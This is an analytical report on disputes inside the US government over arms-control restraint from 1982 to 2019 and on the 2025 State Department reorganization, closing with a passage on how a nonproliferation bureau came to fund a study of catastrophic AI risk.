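Nitze thought the zero option was a good opening bid but did not expect to get it. On a walk outside Geneva in July 1982, he showed his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, a compromise that nobody in Washington had cleared. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy a limited number of cruise missiles, and the Soviets would cut their SS-20s sharply. The Pershing II worried Moscow more than the cruise missiles did, so giving it up was a real concession, though it may not have been a large military sacrifice. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that the missile could not reach Moscow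 and that other American weapons already covered its targets.

ACDA's director, Eugene Rostow, supported the formula. In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a collection of officials' recollections, Graham says that the Joint Chiefs favored it too and that Reagan was receptive when he first heard of it. Perle was out of town, but when he found out, he got Weinberger to ask for another meeting, where Reagan rejected the formula. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "just an inveterate problem solver".

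Peter Swiers, who worked in the State Department's political-military bureau, recalls being sent to tell Nitze that State would not support the formula. Swiers agreed, partly because of verification. Mobile missiles are easy to hide, so inspectors could not have been sure how many there were, whereas under a total ban a single sighting would prove cheating. He also worried about the West German chancellor, who had backed the zero option at American insistence. These are serious objections, and they came from an official who thought Perle had no faith in arms control.

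The Soviets did not take up the formula either. In January 1983 Reagan's national security adviser fired Rostow, ostensibly for giving advice on matters outside his job. Two months later Reagan offered an interim agreement close to Nitze's approach, under which both sides would keep equal, reduced numbers. The talks collapsed that November, when the first Pershing IIs arrived in Germany.

In 1987, however, the two countries agreed to eliminate all these missiles, as the zero option had proposed. Graham, who had considered the proposal an attempt to sabotage the talks, concedes that the outcome surprised him. Nitze and Rostow were willing to accept a limit that Weinberger's office was not, but their compromise would have left some SS-20s in place. Nobody could have known in 1982 that Mikhail Gorbachev would come to power and agree to eliminate them all.

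### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1985 to 1987

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. It banned the testing of defenses based in space, which became a problem in 1983, when Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop such defenses. The dispute was about technologies based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. On the narrow reading, which American officials had given Congress and the allies, the treaty also banned testing these in space. On the broad reading, it allowed each side to test them and banned only their deployment.

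Perle presented the broad reading to other agencies in September 1985. *Battling The Bomb*, Taylor's 1993 magazine profile of ACDA general counsel Graham, says that Graham told Perle he was wrong and spent more than a year writing memos to prove it. Graham believed he was the only government official who spoke up for the narrow reading. A senior Pentagon lawyer agreed with him, but that lawyer's memo never left the Pentagon.

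State provided much of the legal case for the broad reading, which its legal adviser, the former federal judge Abraham Sofaer, endorsed. McFarlane's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* set out the plan for a decisive meeting on October 11, at which Secretary of State George Shultz, not Weinberger, would present the legal assessment. State's leaders may have wanted to prove their loyalty to Reagan or to prevent something worse, according to speculation in *ABM Treaty Mischief Earns Reaganites Another Rap*, a hostile 1987 commentary in the Los Angeles Times. The second motive would be a kind of restraint, but there is little direct evidence for either.

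Nitze, by then an adviser at State, recommended waiting. In *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, he called the law ambiguous and pointed out that the missile defense program planned for the next five years fit the narrow reading anyway. A change would start a fight with Congress and the allies for no immediate benefit. It might also weaken the American complaint about a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which depended on reading the treaty as a whole rather than sentence by sentence.

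Reagan mostly followed this advice. The White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985) called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept the program within the narrow reading for the time being. Shultz announced the policy after several European allies objected to the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*.

Weinberger tried again at a meeting with Reagan on February 3, 1987. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* records that he asked to restructure the program under the broad reading immediately. Shultz agreed on the substance, saying "Cap is right", but wanted five or six months to win over Congress. ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, said everyone accepted the need to move to the broad reading, but he wanted lawyers to check some new evidence first. Reagan wondered why he could not go ahead without telling anyone.

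The Joint Chiefs were at least as cautious as the diplomats. Their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, supported missile defense but said the Chiefs did not know enough to decide on deploying anything in 1993, the date Weinberger had in mind. Shultz added that the Chiefs unanimously thought the United States would not benefit if the Soviets left the treaty.

State and Defense disagreed most clearly over whether to negotiate. Shultz wanted to explore with Moscow which tests the treaty should prohibit. Weinberger refused because he thought any such negotiation would end with the United States prohibiting something. He also said that new prohibitions would almost certainly be unverifiable, an argument he had made the year before in a text published with Ikle's *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*. He may have been right about verification, but it was probably not his main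 reason, since he objected to every new prohibition before anyone had proposed a particular one.

These papers have gaps. The notetaker warned that the February minutes were not verbatim, and the State Department's *SDI and Strategic Modernization* lists three meetings in October 1985 for which historians found handwritten notes but no minutes. The February minutes do support Adelman's story, in Taylor's profile, that Shultz had once accused Graham, in front of Reagan, of leaking a memo. In the minutes, Shultz complains that a paper by ACDA's general counsel had gone straight to the press, and Adelman defends it as only a compilation of past statements.

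Graham's memos may have helped defeat Weinberger's push, as Taylor says, but the officials present worried more that Congress would cut the program's funding if they surprised it. Senator Sam Nunn concluded from the Senate's original debate on the treaty that the narrow reading was correct, and later in 1987 Congress blocked tests that went beyond it. In May 1987, Nitze had joined Sofaer at a press conference to defend the broad reading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

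### Nuclear tests, 1993 and 1995

In 1992 Congress passed a law that stopped American nuclear tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 more tests over three years, followed by a lasting halt unless another country tested. When Bill Clinton took office, every national security agency wanted to carry out the 15 tests. Most also wanted any test ban treaty to permit explosions of up to one kiloton, equal to a thousand tons of TNT.

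ACDA had no political appointees then, because State hoped to absorb the agency and the White House had not nominated any. Graham therefore became acting director, with a vote on the matter. Some people suggested that an acting director could reasonably stay neutral, but Graham decided that ACDA would oppose both the tests and the one-kiloton exemption.

Graham argued that the tests were close to pointless. Three of the five allowed each year were for new safety devices that would have cost about $6 billion and that the military did not want to buy. A conference in 1995 would decide whether to extend the NPT permanently, and countries without nuclear weapons had long judged whether the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the bargain by whether they accepted a test ban. Resumed American testing would probably have led Russia and France to resume as well, and might have prevented the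 permanent extension. Graham also asked how Washington could persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory while emphasizing how useful such weapons were.

General Barry McCaffrey, who handled these issues for the Joint Chiefs, encouraged him, saying that his job was to defend the NPT and that anything less would be dereliction of duty. But at the first cabinet-level meeting, in May 1993, Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Defense Secretary Les Aspin both insisted on the 15 tests, calling them the deal struck with Congress. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called nuclear weapons the nation's "crown jewels" and urged caution.

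Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, then asked for two weeks to study the question and came out against testing, contrary to her department's earlier position. She brought laboratory experts who said the weapons would stay safe and reliable for at least ten years. Powell said that if O'Leary told him he did not need tests, he did not want them. That left ACDA, Energy and the White House science adviser on one side, and State and the Pentagon's civilians on the other. Clinton extended the moratorium on July 3.

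ACDA had won an argument for restraint against the State Department as well as the Pentagon. Graham acknowledges in his memoir that he had a lot of help, from Congress and above all from O'Leary. He also made concessions. ACDA accepted an exemption for experiments with a yield of up to four pounds, and it did not oppose a proposal from the Joint Chiefs to let the United States leave a treaty easily after ten years. Taylor's profile gives much the same account, but Graham was its main source, so it does not independently confirm his memoir. Taylor also reports that the Defense Department helped ACDA fend off a State Department takeover that spring, which suggests that the Pentagon did not see the agency as much of a threat.

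The exemption became a separate dispute in 1995. The Pentagon proposed that a treaty allow explosions of up to 500 tons for the next ten years, to check that repaired weapons still worked. A test that size would show whether the gas that boosts a bomb's first stage ignites properly. Defense Secretary William Perry said his department was still weighing options from no tests to tests of several hundred tons. ACDA, under its new director, John Holum, favored a complete ban.

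A panel of scientists and weapons designers advised that the four-pound experiments were unnecessary and the larger tests not essential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995). The panel thought the government could keep its weapons reliable by monitoring them as they aged and refurbishing them when necessary. Clinton agreed, and in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995) he promised to negotiate a "true zero yield" treaty, with safeguards that included money for the weapons laboratories and a way to withdraw if a vital weapon could no longer be certified without testing.

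The Independent's *US backs end to nuclear testing* describes Clinton as overruling his Pentagon advisers. His decision is evidence against the idea that the military can veto any limit it dislikes. But the military got generous safeguards as consolation, and the Joint Chiefs later supported the treaty.

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Corden lists doubts about whether untested weapons would stay reliable and whether other countries could cheat undetected. The treaty has never entered into force, so the United States has relied on the voluntary moratorium that came out of the 1993 dispute. A president can end the moratorium without asking the Senate.

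### Chemical weapons and landmines

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in January 1993, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of factories and military sites. ACDA, the State Department and the Pentagon's leaders all wanted the Senate to approve it. General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that American forces would be better off with the treaty. Congress had already ordered most of the American chemical weapons destroyed, so the military gave up little by accepting a ban that also applied to other countries.

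One of the harder arguments inside the government was about tear gas. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep using it in some situations, such as rescuing a downed pilot or fighting an enemy that hid behind civilians. The Senate protected that right when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997. The treaty's opponents were mainly conservative senators and former officials, including former defense secretaries Caspar Weinberger, James Schlesinger and Donald Rumsfeld.

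Landmines were harder for the military to give up. In 1994 Clinton called for the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines, which kill and maim civilians for decades after a war. But the army counted on mines to slow a North Korean invasion. It also used systems in which anti-personnel mines stop enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's ambassador to the UN and later Secretary of State, pressed for faster progress toward a ban. The Joint Chiefs would not accept one without exceptions. However, a group of retired officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the 1991 Gulf War, publicly told Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible.

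At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the American delegation asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep the mixed systems and more time to comply. The other governments refused, and Clinton did not sign. Barack Obama later limited the use of these mines to Korea. Donald Trump removed the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

State's diplomats presented the military's exceptions in Oslo, so an observer who knew only what they said there would have concluded that State agreed with the Joint Chiefs. What American delegates have said more recently in Geneva about autonomous weapons may likewise not reflect State's own view.

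### John Bolton and the biological weapons protocol, 2001

In 1995 governments began to negotiate a protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention through declarations by each state and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. John Bolton, then the Under Secretary in charge of the T family, went further that December, when the American delegation used the last day of a review conference to propose ending the negotiating group's mandate. The conference had to suspend its work for a year.

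State led this refusal. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would expose American biodefense research and companies' trade secrets without catching cheaters. Visits to American laboratories would have been a real burden on the United States, so accepting them would have shown restraint. It is less clear whether the protocol would have justified that burden, because a small weapons program can look much like ordinary research.

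Bolton was only one cause. By May 2001, the month he took office, a review by several agencies had reportedly already come out against the draft. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department had been skeptical under Clinton, when Mahley also represented the United States in the talks. A different Under Secretary might well have rejected the same text. Bolton's influence is easier to see in the attempt to end the negotiations altogether, which left no chance of a better draft. His memoir, *Surrender Is Not an Option* (2007), portrays many career diplomats as too fond of agreements. The account is partisan, but like Poblete's later complaints, it implies that some of the staff would have preferred another policy.

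The arms controllers had few chances to argue for either side. The Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Advances* reported in 2005 that the arms control bureau had spent much of its time overseeing old treaties, because George W. Bush had little interest in new ones. The department's inspector general reportedly found that the bureau had too little work. Bush initially resisted a written agreement with Russia on nuclear reductions, but prodding from Vladimir Putin changed his mind, and he signed a short treaty in 2002.

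### New START and the end of the missile treaty

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. State negotiated the treaty, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, both supported it. Before the United States agreed to the limits, Pentagon planners had studied how many weapons they needed, and the military had decided it could accept the numbers. The main fight was with Republican senators. Obama promised more than $80 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, partly to win their votes, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 to 26.

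The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 over Russia's violations. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, was the leading advocate of withdrawal, and State's senior officials defended the decision.

Military officers were divided over the INF Treaty. Admiral Harry Harris, the commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that it put the United States at a disadvantage against China. That same year General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the military could meet all its current requirements without breaking the treaty, since it could hit the same targets from ships and aircraft. Jim Mattis, the defense secretary, reportedly wanted more time to consult allies before withdrawing. There is no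 public evidence that State's arms control bureau argued to save the treaty. If career officials did so in private, their memos may not be released for decades.

### How often they argued for restraint and won

Arms control offices supported a limit on American forces in six of these nine disputes: the walk in the woods proposal on the Pershing II, both decisions on nuclear tests, chemical weapons, landmines and New START. They won four and lost on the Pershing II and landmines. In the ABM dispute, the heads of State and ACDA accepted the looser reading of the treaty in principle and objected only to adopting it so quickly. In the 2001 and 2019 disputes, State's own leaders opposed the limit.

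This sample is small and unrepresentative. A dispute reaches the president, and later the historians, only if somebody refuses to give way. If Graham had stayed neutral in 1993, as some people suggested, the agencies would have agreed on 15 tests, leaving no dispute to study. Memoirs and profiles also favor brave dissenters, and the walk in the woods became a Broadway play. These offices could easily have argued for restraint less than two-thirds of the time.

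The Joint Chiefs did not always oppose the arms controllers, and they backed both treaties that the Senate approved. Their support mattered a great deal but did not settle every case. In 1982 they initially supported Nitze's formula, but that support could not overcome Weinberger's opposition. In 1995 Clinton chose a zero-yield ban over the Pentagon's proposal. In both Reagan-era disputes, the Pentagon's civilian appointees opposed limits more strongly than the officers did.

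Political appointees explain much of the change from one period to another. In 1987 Graham, a lawyer at ACDA, opposed the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, but the director above him told Reagan that everyone accepted it. In 1993 Graham was still a lawyer at ACDA but had no director above him, and the agency opposed the rest of the government. The president and Congress had also changed, so the lack of a director may not be the only cause. Sofaer's career also suggests that appointees matter. In *Abraham D. Sofaer Oral History*, he says that Shultz hired him to help make policy, and that many lawyers in his office would not have made one of his major decisions, which was to end the general American acceptance of the World Court's authority.

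In 1993 ACDA and State gave the same president opposite advice on nuclear testing, so appointees cannot fully explain which side the arms controllers took. ACDA had a narrower purpose, while Secretary of State Christopher had many interests to protect besides the NPT. Because ACDA had its own vote, Clinton heard the case against testing even though Christopher disagreed with it. Since ACDA was merged into State in 1999, an arms control official with the same view has had to persuade the Secretary first.

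The table gives each group's position as far as the evidence shows it.

| Dispute | ACDA or State | Pentagon civilians | Joint Chiefs | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up the Pershing II, 1982 | ACDA's director and Nitze for; State against | Against | For at first | Reagan | Rejected |
| Looser reading of the ABM Treaty, 1985–87 | State's and ACDA's leaders for, but not yet; ACDA's general counsel against | For, immediately | For missile defense, but wanted the Soviets to stay in the treaty | Reagan, then Congress | Testing stayed within the narrow reading |
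| Extending the test moratorium, 1993 | ACDA for; State against | Against | Cautious, then deferred to the energy secretary | Clinton | Extended |
| Zero-yield test ban, 1995 | ACDA for | Wanted to allow tests of up to 500 tons | Accepted zero with safeguards | Clinton | Adopted, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993–97 | For | For | For, with an exception for tear gas | Senate | Approved |
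| Landmine ban, 1994–97 | Albright for faster progress; diplomats presented the military's exceptions | Against without exceptions | Against without exceptions | Clinton | Not signed |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | State against | Against | No separate public position | Bush | Rejected |
| New START, 2010 | State for | For | For | Obama, then the Senate | Approved |
| Leaving the 1987 missile treaty, 2018–19 | State's leaders for leaving | Mattis reportedly wanted more time | Vice chairman had said the military could manage within it | Trump | The United States left |

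## How have reorganizations changed these offices?

When the State Department absorbed ACDA in 1999, arms control officials lost their separate vote but kept their own bureaus there. Later secretaries rearranged those bureaus, and in 2025 Marco Rubio merged the two for arms control and nonproliferation.

| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Bill Clinton | ACDA joins State, which creates the under secretary's post and has separate bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation, and verification and compliance |
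| 2005 | George W. Bush | The arms control and nonproliferation bureaus merge into ISN; the verification bureau also takes on the implementation of agreements |
| 2010 | Barack Obama | The verification bureau takes several offices from ISN and becomes AVC, so arms control has a bureau of its own again |
| By May 2024 | Joe Biden | AVC becomes ADS |
| 2025 | Donald Trump | ADS and ISN merge into ACN, and Rubio creates ET |

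### From ACDA to ADS

The Clinton administration presented the 1999 merger as a way to make arms control more central to American diplomacy. It was also a concession to Senator Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who had long wanted to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Clinton announced the merger in April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention. To make up for the agency's lost independence, the new under secretary was supposed to be a senior adviser to the president on nuclear issues. Schwartz and Wier write that State never fully built the strong office that this role implied.

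In 2005, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice argued that merging two of the bureaus would help keep unconventional weapons away from terrorists. Some members of Congress, including then-Senator Joe Biden, asked for more time to study the plan. The department set up ISN that September while Biden was still objecting, according to Boese in *State Department Announces Reorganization*. Some officials thought the merger made sense in a changed world, but others suspected that it was meant to make arms control and treaties less prominent. John Wolf, a former head of the nonproliferation bureau, thought that good leadership mattered much more than structure.

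Events over the next few years mostly support Wolf's view. Obama wanted a treaty, and the United States negotiated New START in 2009 and early 2010 even though State had no bureau dedicated to arms control. The head of the verification bureau led the talks.

Later in 2010 the administration gave the verification bureau more offices and renamed it AVC. Senator Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed putting arms control and verification in the same bureau, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). The usual argument for separating them is that officials who negotiated an agreement may be slow to admit that the other side is cheating on it.

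The bureau's next name, ADS, dropped "verification" and "compliance" and added "deterrence". In May 2024, Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* described the change as recent. The bureau was still responsible for making sure that countries complied with agreements, so the new name probably changed its image more than its work. But the name suggests that the bureau was already advertising its contribution to American military strength before Trump returned to office.

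### The 2025 merger and layoffs

Republicans in Congress were considering a merger before Rubio announced one. Keith Self, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2025 hearing, asked Poblete whether State could combine ADS and ISN. She thought State could reduce the two bureaus to perhaps five or six offices. But she warned against mixing negotiations and aid money with verification, a concern much like Lugar's.

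Rubio's department-wide plan of April 22, 2025, reduced the number of bureaus and offices from 734 to 602 and cut staff in the United States by 15 percent. Rubio blamed a "bloated bureaucracy" for stifling innovation and wasting resources. According to Just Security, the plan called the merged bureau Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Stability, but the department later dropped "Stability." Congress had written very little of the old structure into law. In the two bureaus, it had authorized only the post of assistant secretary for verification and compliance, and it had never authorized ISN.

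A federal court's order held up the layoffs until the Supreme Court lifted it in July. On July 11 the department began dismissing 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers, and it expected nearly 3,000 people to leave in all, according to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). Rubio said the aim was not to get rid of people, and that some of the positions being cut were vacant or soon would be. "If you close the bureau, you don't need those positions," he told reporters, as quoted in PBS's *State Department is firing over 1300 employees under Trump administration plan*.

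Luck also affected who lost their jobs. Government Executive (2025) reported that diplomats could be laid off because they were in the United States on May 29, the day Rubio approved the final plan, even if they were home for only a few days. The Foreign Service officers then spent months on paid leave. The department dismissed them on May 5, 2026, while it was recruiting new officers, according to JBizNews' *State Department Finalizes Layoffs of More Than 200 Diplomats*.

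State does not seem to have published how many of these people came from ADS and ISN. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025) reported that the cuts eliminated the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team. Mark Goodman, a retired State Department scientist, said in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that State had lost its whole office for multilateral disarmament diplomacy, which is probably the same team. He also said the nonproliferation bureau had lost the office that led its work on nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea.

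Offices that were kept also lost staff. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) published an account by a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who had managed programs worth more than $50 million. Congress had established the adviser's office by law, so it stayed on the organization chart, but the department laid off the adviser.

In September 2025, eight Democratic members of Congress asked Rubio which experts had left and who would now represent the United States in various negotiations. Their letter, released by the Office of Rep. John Garamendi, listed the CCW, where talks on autonomous weapons take place. DiNanno was still waiting for Senate confirmation, and the arms control offices had gone through the layoffs without a confirmed under secretary.

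The letter also asked about reports that ADS and ISN had both lost the offices that dealt with Congress and the public. Poblete had recommended this change in March to make the department's message more consistent. DiNanno later described a central outreach office for the whole T family. A central office may well be more efficient, but it makes it harder for Congress to find out when bureaus disagree.

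### What happened to the technology offices

State had tried to create a bureau for threats from new technology before ET. The first Trump administration planned one for cyberspace and emerging technologies, including AI. The Arms Control Association reported that Eliot Engel, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, held up the plan in June 2019 because he thought the bureau would focus too narrowly on cybersecurity.

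The Biden administration then created two offices outside the T family. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in 2022 and reported to the deputy secretary. The office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology coordinated policy on technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The State Department mentioned the intensifying competition to develop these technologies when it announced the envoy's office, so restraining them was not the office's only purpose.

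Rubio broke up the cyber bureau. He moved it to the department's economic side, according to Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025), and Cybersecurity Dive called the move a demotion. On July 1, 2025, the bureau's division for responding to cyberattacks went to ET and its strategy team went to an under secretary's staff, according to CyberScoop. The team that managed foreign cyber aid stayed in the bureau. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, objected that Congress had deliberately put these functions together, according to *FDD sees potential cyber coordination issues under State Dept. reorganization plan* (Livesay, 2025).

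Cybersecurity Dive noted that the division that went to ET had also promoted international norms for behavior in cyberspace. ET therefore inherited some work on rules meant to apply to everyone and may be less one-sided than its mission suggests.

The department closed the envoy's office. It had told Congress that the cyber bureau would take over the office's work, but then dismissed most of the experts who did it, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated*. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked for the envoy, agreed that some science and technology offices overlapped, but was surprised that the department laid off AI teams while the White House was calling AI a priority. A department spokesperson said that many of the offices it was closing were redundant or had outdated purposes.

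State did not formally notify Congress of ET's creation until March 2026, about eight months after it began moving staff there. ET's head is Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently run the American embassy in Beijing as chargé d'affaires. ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* reported that officials named Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups as ET's main concerns. The officials did not disclose its budget or staff size.

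ET's place under the arms control under secretary could still be useful. In Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, called it "the right instinct" because it puts AI, cyberspace and space in the same strategic conversation as nuclear weapons. But so far State has described ET's job almost entirely as dealing with what adversaries do, and ET's public mission doesn't require it to consider limits on American systems.

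### Which office has the Declaration now?

Military AI is now mainly ET's responsibility, and the diplomats who deal with AI threats every day work there. But the State Department does not seem to have stated in any public document which office is responsible for the Declaration. ACN is probably its formal owner, because it took over the work of ADS, which had promoted the Declaration.

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the Declaration process stopped when the administration changed, months before the merger, so the merger did not end the meetings. But it abolished the bureau most likely to revive the process.

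In September 2025, Self introduced a bill that would write the new structure into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5247* (2025) would make the head of ET the Secretary's adviser on lethal autonomous systems and emerging uses of AI. ET would also be responsible for "mitigating threats resulting from military applications of emerging technologies". ACN would handle verification of and compliance with arms control agreements "or commitments", a phrase broad enough to include the Declaration. ACN could therefore be responsible for the Declaration while ET was responsible for its subject, military AI. Neither bureau would have an explicit duty to negotiate limits on military AI.

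The bill would treat ACN less generously than the other bureaus in the T family. It authorizes money specifically for each of the other four, but not for ACN, and lists duties for the head of ET but not for the head of ACN. It would also remove "arms control" from the under secretary's title, leaving "International Security Affairs". Some of this may just be loose drafting, since the under secretary would still be responsible for arms control and could fund ACN from a general account.

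The bill does not seem to have become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Without such a law, a future secretary of state could separate the bureaus again about as easily as Rubio merged them.

### DiNanno's account of the new structure

DiNanno defended the reorganization before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on March 24, 2026. He described five bureaus and three smaller offices with a combined budget of $9.1 billion. He said that ADS and ISN had been "often at odds" before the merger and that their work was now "integrated, aligned, and complementary".

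DiNanno also said he was keeping a promise from his confirmation hearing to "reassess our participation in any agreement that constrains the United States". That promise covers every agreement that involves American restraint, though a review doesn't have to end in withdrawal. DiNanno also promised to pursue agreements that improve American security, and said that Trump wanted a world with fewer nuclear weapons. But an official who starts by asking whether an agreement constrains the United States is likely to give less weight to what it prevents other countries from doing.

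He justified ET by saying that the department previously "did not anticipate or respond to" adversaries' use of new technology as a weapon. This was an exaggeration, because ADS had worked on military AI and the cyber bureau had a division for responding to attacks, which ET took over. A fairer argument for ET would be that these efforts were scattered.

Most of the successes DiNanno listed for ACN came from the kind of work ISN used to do. ACN had brought one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into force and finished negotiating five more. It had also sent foreign governments more than 100 requests to stop shipments that could help build illicit missiles. On nuclear arms control, DiNanno reported progress in talks with other nuclear powers, and praise from other countries, but no agreement.

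Eight months is too short to judge ACN's arms control work, especially when an agreement also depends on Russia and China. The imbalance could still affect how the bureau behaves, because its assistant secretary can show results from stopped shipments within a few months, while an arms control negotiation may take years and produce nothing. When ADS was separate, its head could not cite stopped shipments as results.

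### One bureau or two?

Schwartz and Wier, who both held senior State Department posts, make the best case for the merger. ADS and ISN each had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, and it could be hard to explain to foreign diplomats, or even other appointees, why the department needed both. They think arms control has stalled because Russia and China are not interested, and that a second assistant secretary would not change this.

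They also expect a larger T family to have more influence. Adding the counterterrorism and anti-drug bureaus would roughly double its staff from 2024 levels and let it combine military aid, police training and border security help into one offer. T could then make some of that aid conditional on cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons. This could work well with countries that want American aid, but China and Russia don't receive it. The under secretary's own office may also be too small to use the new powers. In 2024, every other policy under secretary had a considerably larger staff.

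Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, argues by contrast that fewer senior officials will have time for arms control, because there is one assistant secretary instead of two and the under secretary is also responsible for terrorism and drug trafficking. Current and former officials told him that the merger would probably reduce the government's ability to deal with arms control. James O'Brien, a former assistant secretary for Europe, told the House committee in March 2025 that much of the expertise behind past agreements was in ADS, and that firing the people who had it would make it harder to achieve the nuclear reductions that Trump wanted.

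Goodman was more concerned about the next generation of officials, who learn much of this work from their predecessors. The layoffs removed many of the people who would have taught them. That loss could last longer than any change to the department's structure, because a new secretary can recreate a bureau in a few months but can't replace a negotiator's twenty years of experience that quickly.

Much of the case against the reorganization is about the layoffs rather than the merger, and Rubio could have combined the bureaus without laying anyone off. Schwartz and Wier themselves called the planned staff cuts concerning, and wrote that money and staff would matter much more than whether the bureaus were combined.

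### What is an internal quarrel worth?

DiNanno gave no examples of disagreements between ADS and ISN, so it is hard to know whether they were about policy or just about which bureau was in charge. But disagreement between bureaus can sometimes encourage restraint.

Suppose China proposed that neither country use AI to decide whether a missile attack is under way. Officials who protect American technology might refuse to discuss it, because the talks could reveal how American warning systems work. Arms control officials might want to explore the idea. If the two groups worked in separate bureaus, both assistant secretaries would have to clear the reply. If they disagreed, the under secretary or the Secretary would probably receive a memo with both arguments. In a single bureau, one assistant secretary could settle the question and send up one recommendation, and the Secretary might never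 learn that some officials had wanted to talk.

The public would probably not see either memo for decades. But a memo with two positions puts the case for restraint in front of someone who can act on it and leaves a record for historians. Congress would also have two Senate-confirmed officials to question instead of one.

The 1993 dispute over nuclear testing is the best evidence that an arms control office's independence can matter, because ACDA could tell Clinton that the Secretary of State was wrong. ADS and ISN never had that much independence from each other, because they reported to the same under secretary, who could settle their disputes before they reached the Secretary. Arms controllers had therefore lost most of their independence in 1999, and the 2025 merger removed the weaker separation between the two bureaus.

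A separate bureau does not always argue for restraint. Lugar and Poblete wanted to protect verification from the negotiators. An independent verification bureau might discover cheating that negotiators would prefer to overlook, but it could also regularly give opponents of an agreement grounds to object. ISN could sometimes have been more restrained than ADS. For example, ISN might have opposed sharing missile technology with an ally, while ADS supported it to strengthen deterrence.

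Disagreements between bureaus can also weaken State, because the Pentagon can exploit them in the interagency process. A united T family is better placed to win an argument there, and if the under secretary wanted limits, one bureau might achieve more than two. The merger therefore makes the choice of under secretary more important, and the current one has promised to reassess agreements that constrain the United States.

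Keeping ADS as a second arms control bureau would probably not have changed recent American policy on military AI. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI, though it had supported the previous year's version. Political appointees would have led ADS too, with the same instructions from the White House.

ACN and ET could also come to disagree about AI, because ACN's interest in preventing accidents might sometimes conflict with ET's interest in punishing adversaries. DiNanno told the Senate that ACN's diplomacy was supposed to "reduce unintentional escalation", which a faulty warning system or an autonomous drone could cause. ACN therefore has a reason to ask for a say in AI policy, though there is no public sign that it has done so.

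## Why did a nonproliferation bureau pay for a study of catastrophic AI risk?

Before ISN became part of ACN, it offered $250,000 for a study of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, including through loss of human control. This was unusual for a bureau that worked on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is also the clearest case of an American arms control office addressing the main worry of people concerned with AI safety.

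### How the question reached ISN

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had run an AI company, began briefing American officials on AI risk in 2021. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had convinced them that AI would improve quickly as companies trained larger models. Their small firm, Gladstone AI, also included Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official.

According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but said another team or department was responsible for them. In late 2021 the firm reached ISN, where several teams had a mandate to work with other agencies on dangers from emerging technologies. Jeremie Harris says in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that they "happened upon" the right team. This account is the Harrises' own, and the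 State Department did not answer TIME's questions. But it is plausible, since no department was responsible for catastrophic AI risk at the time.

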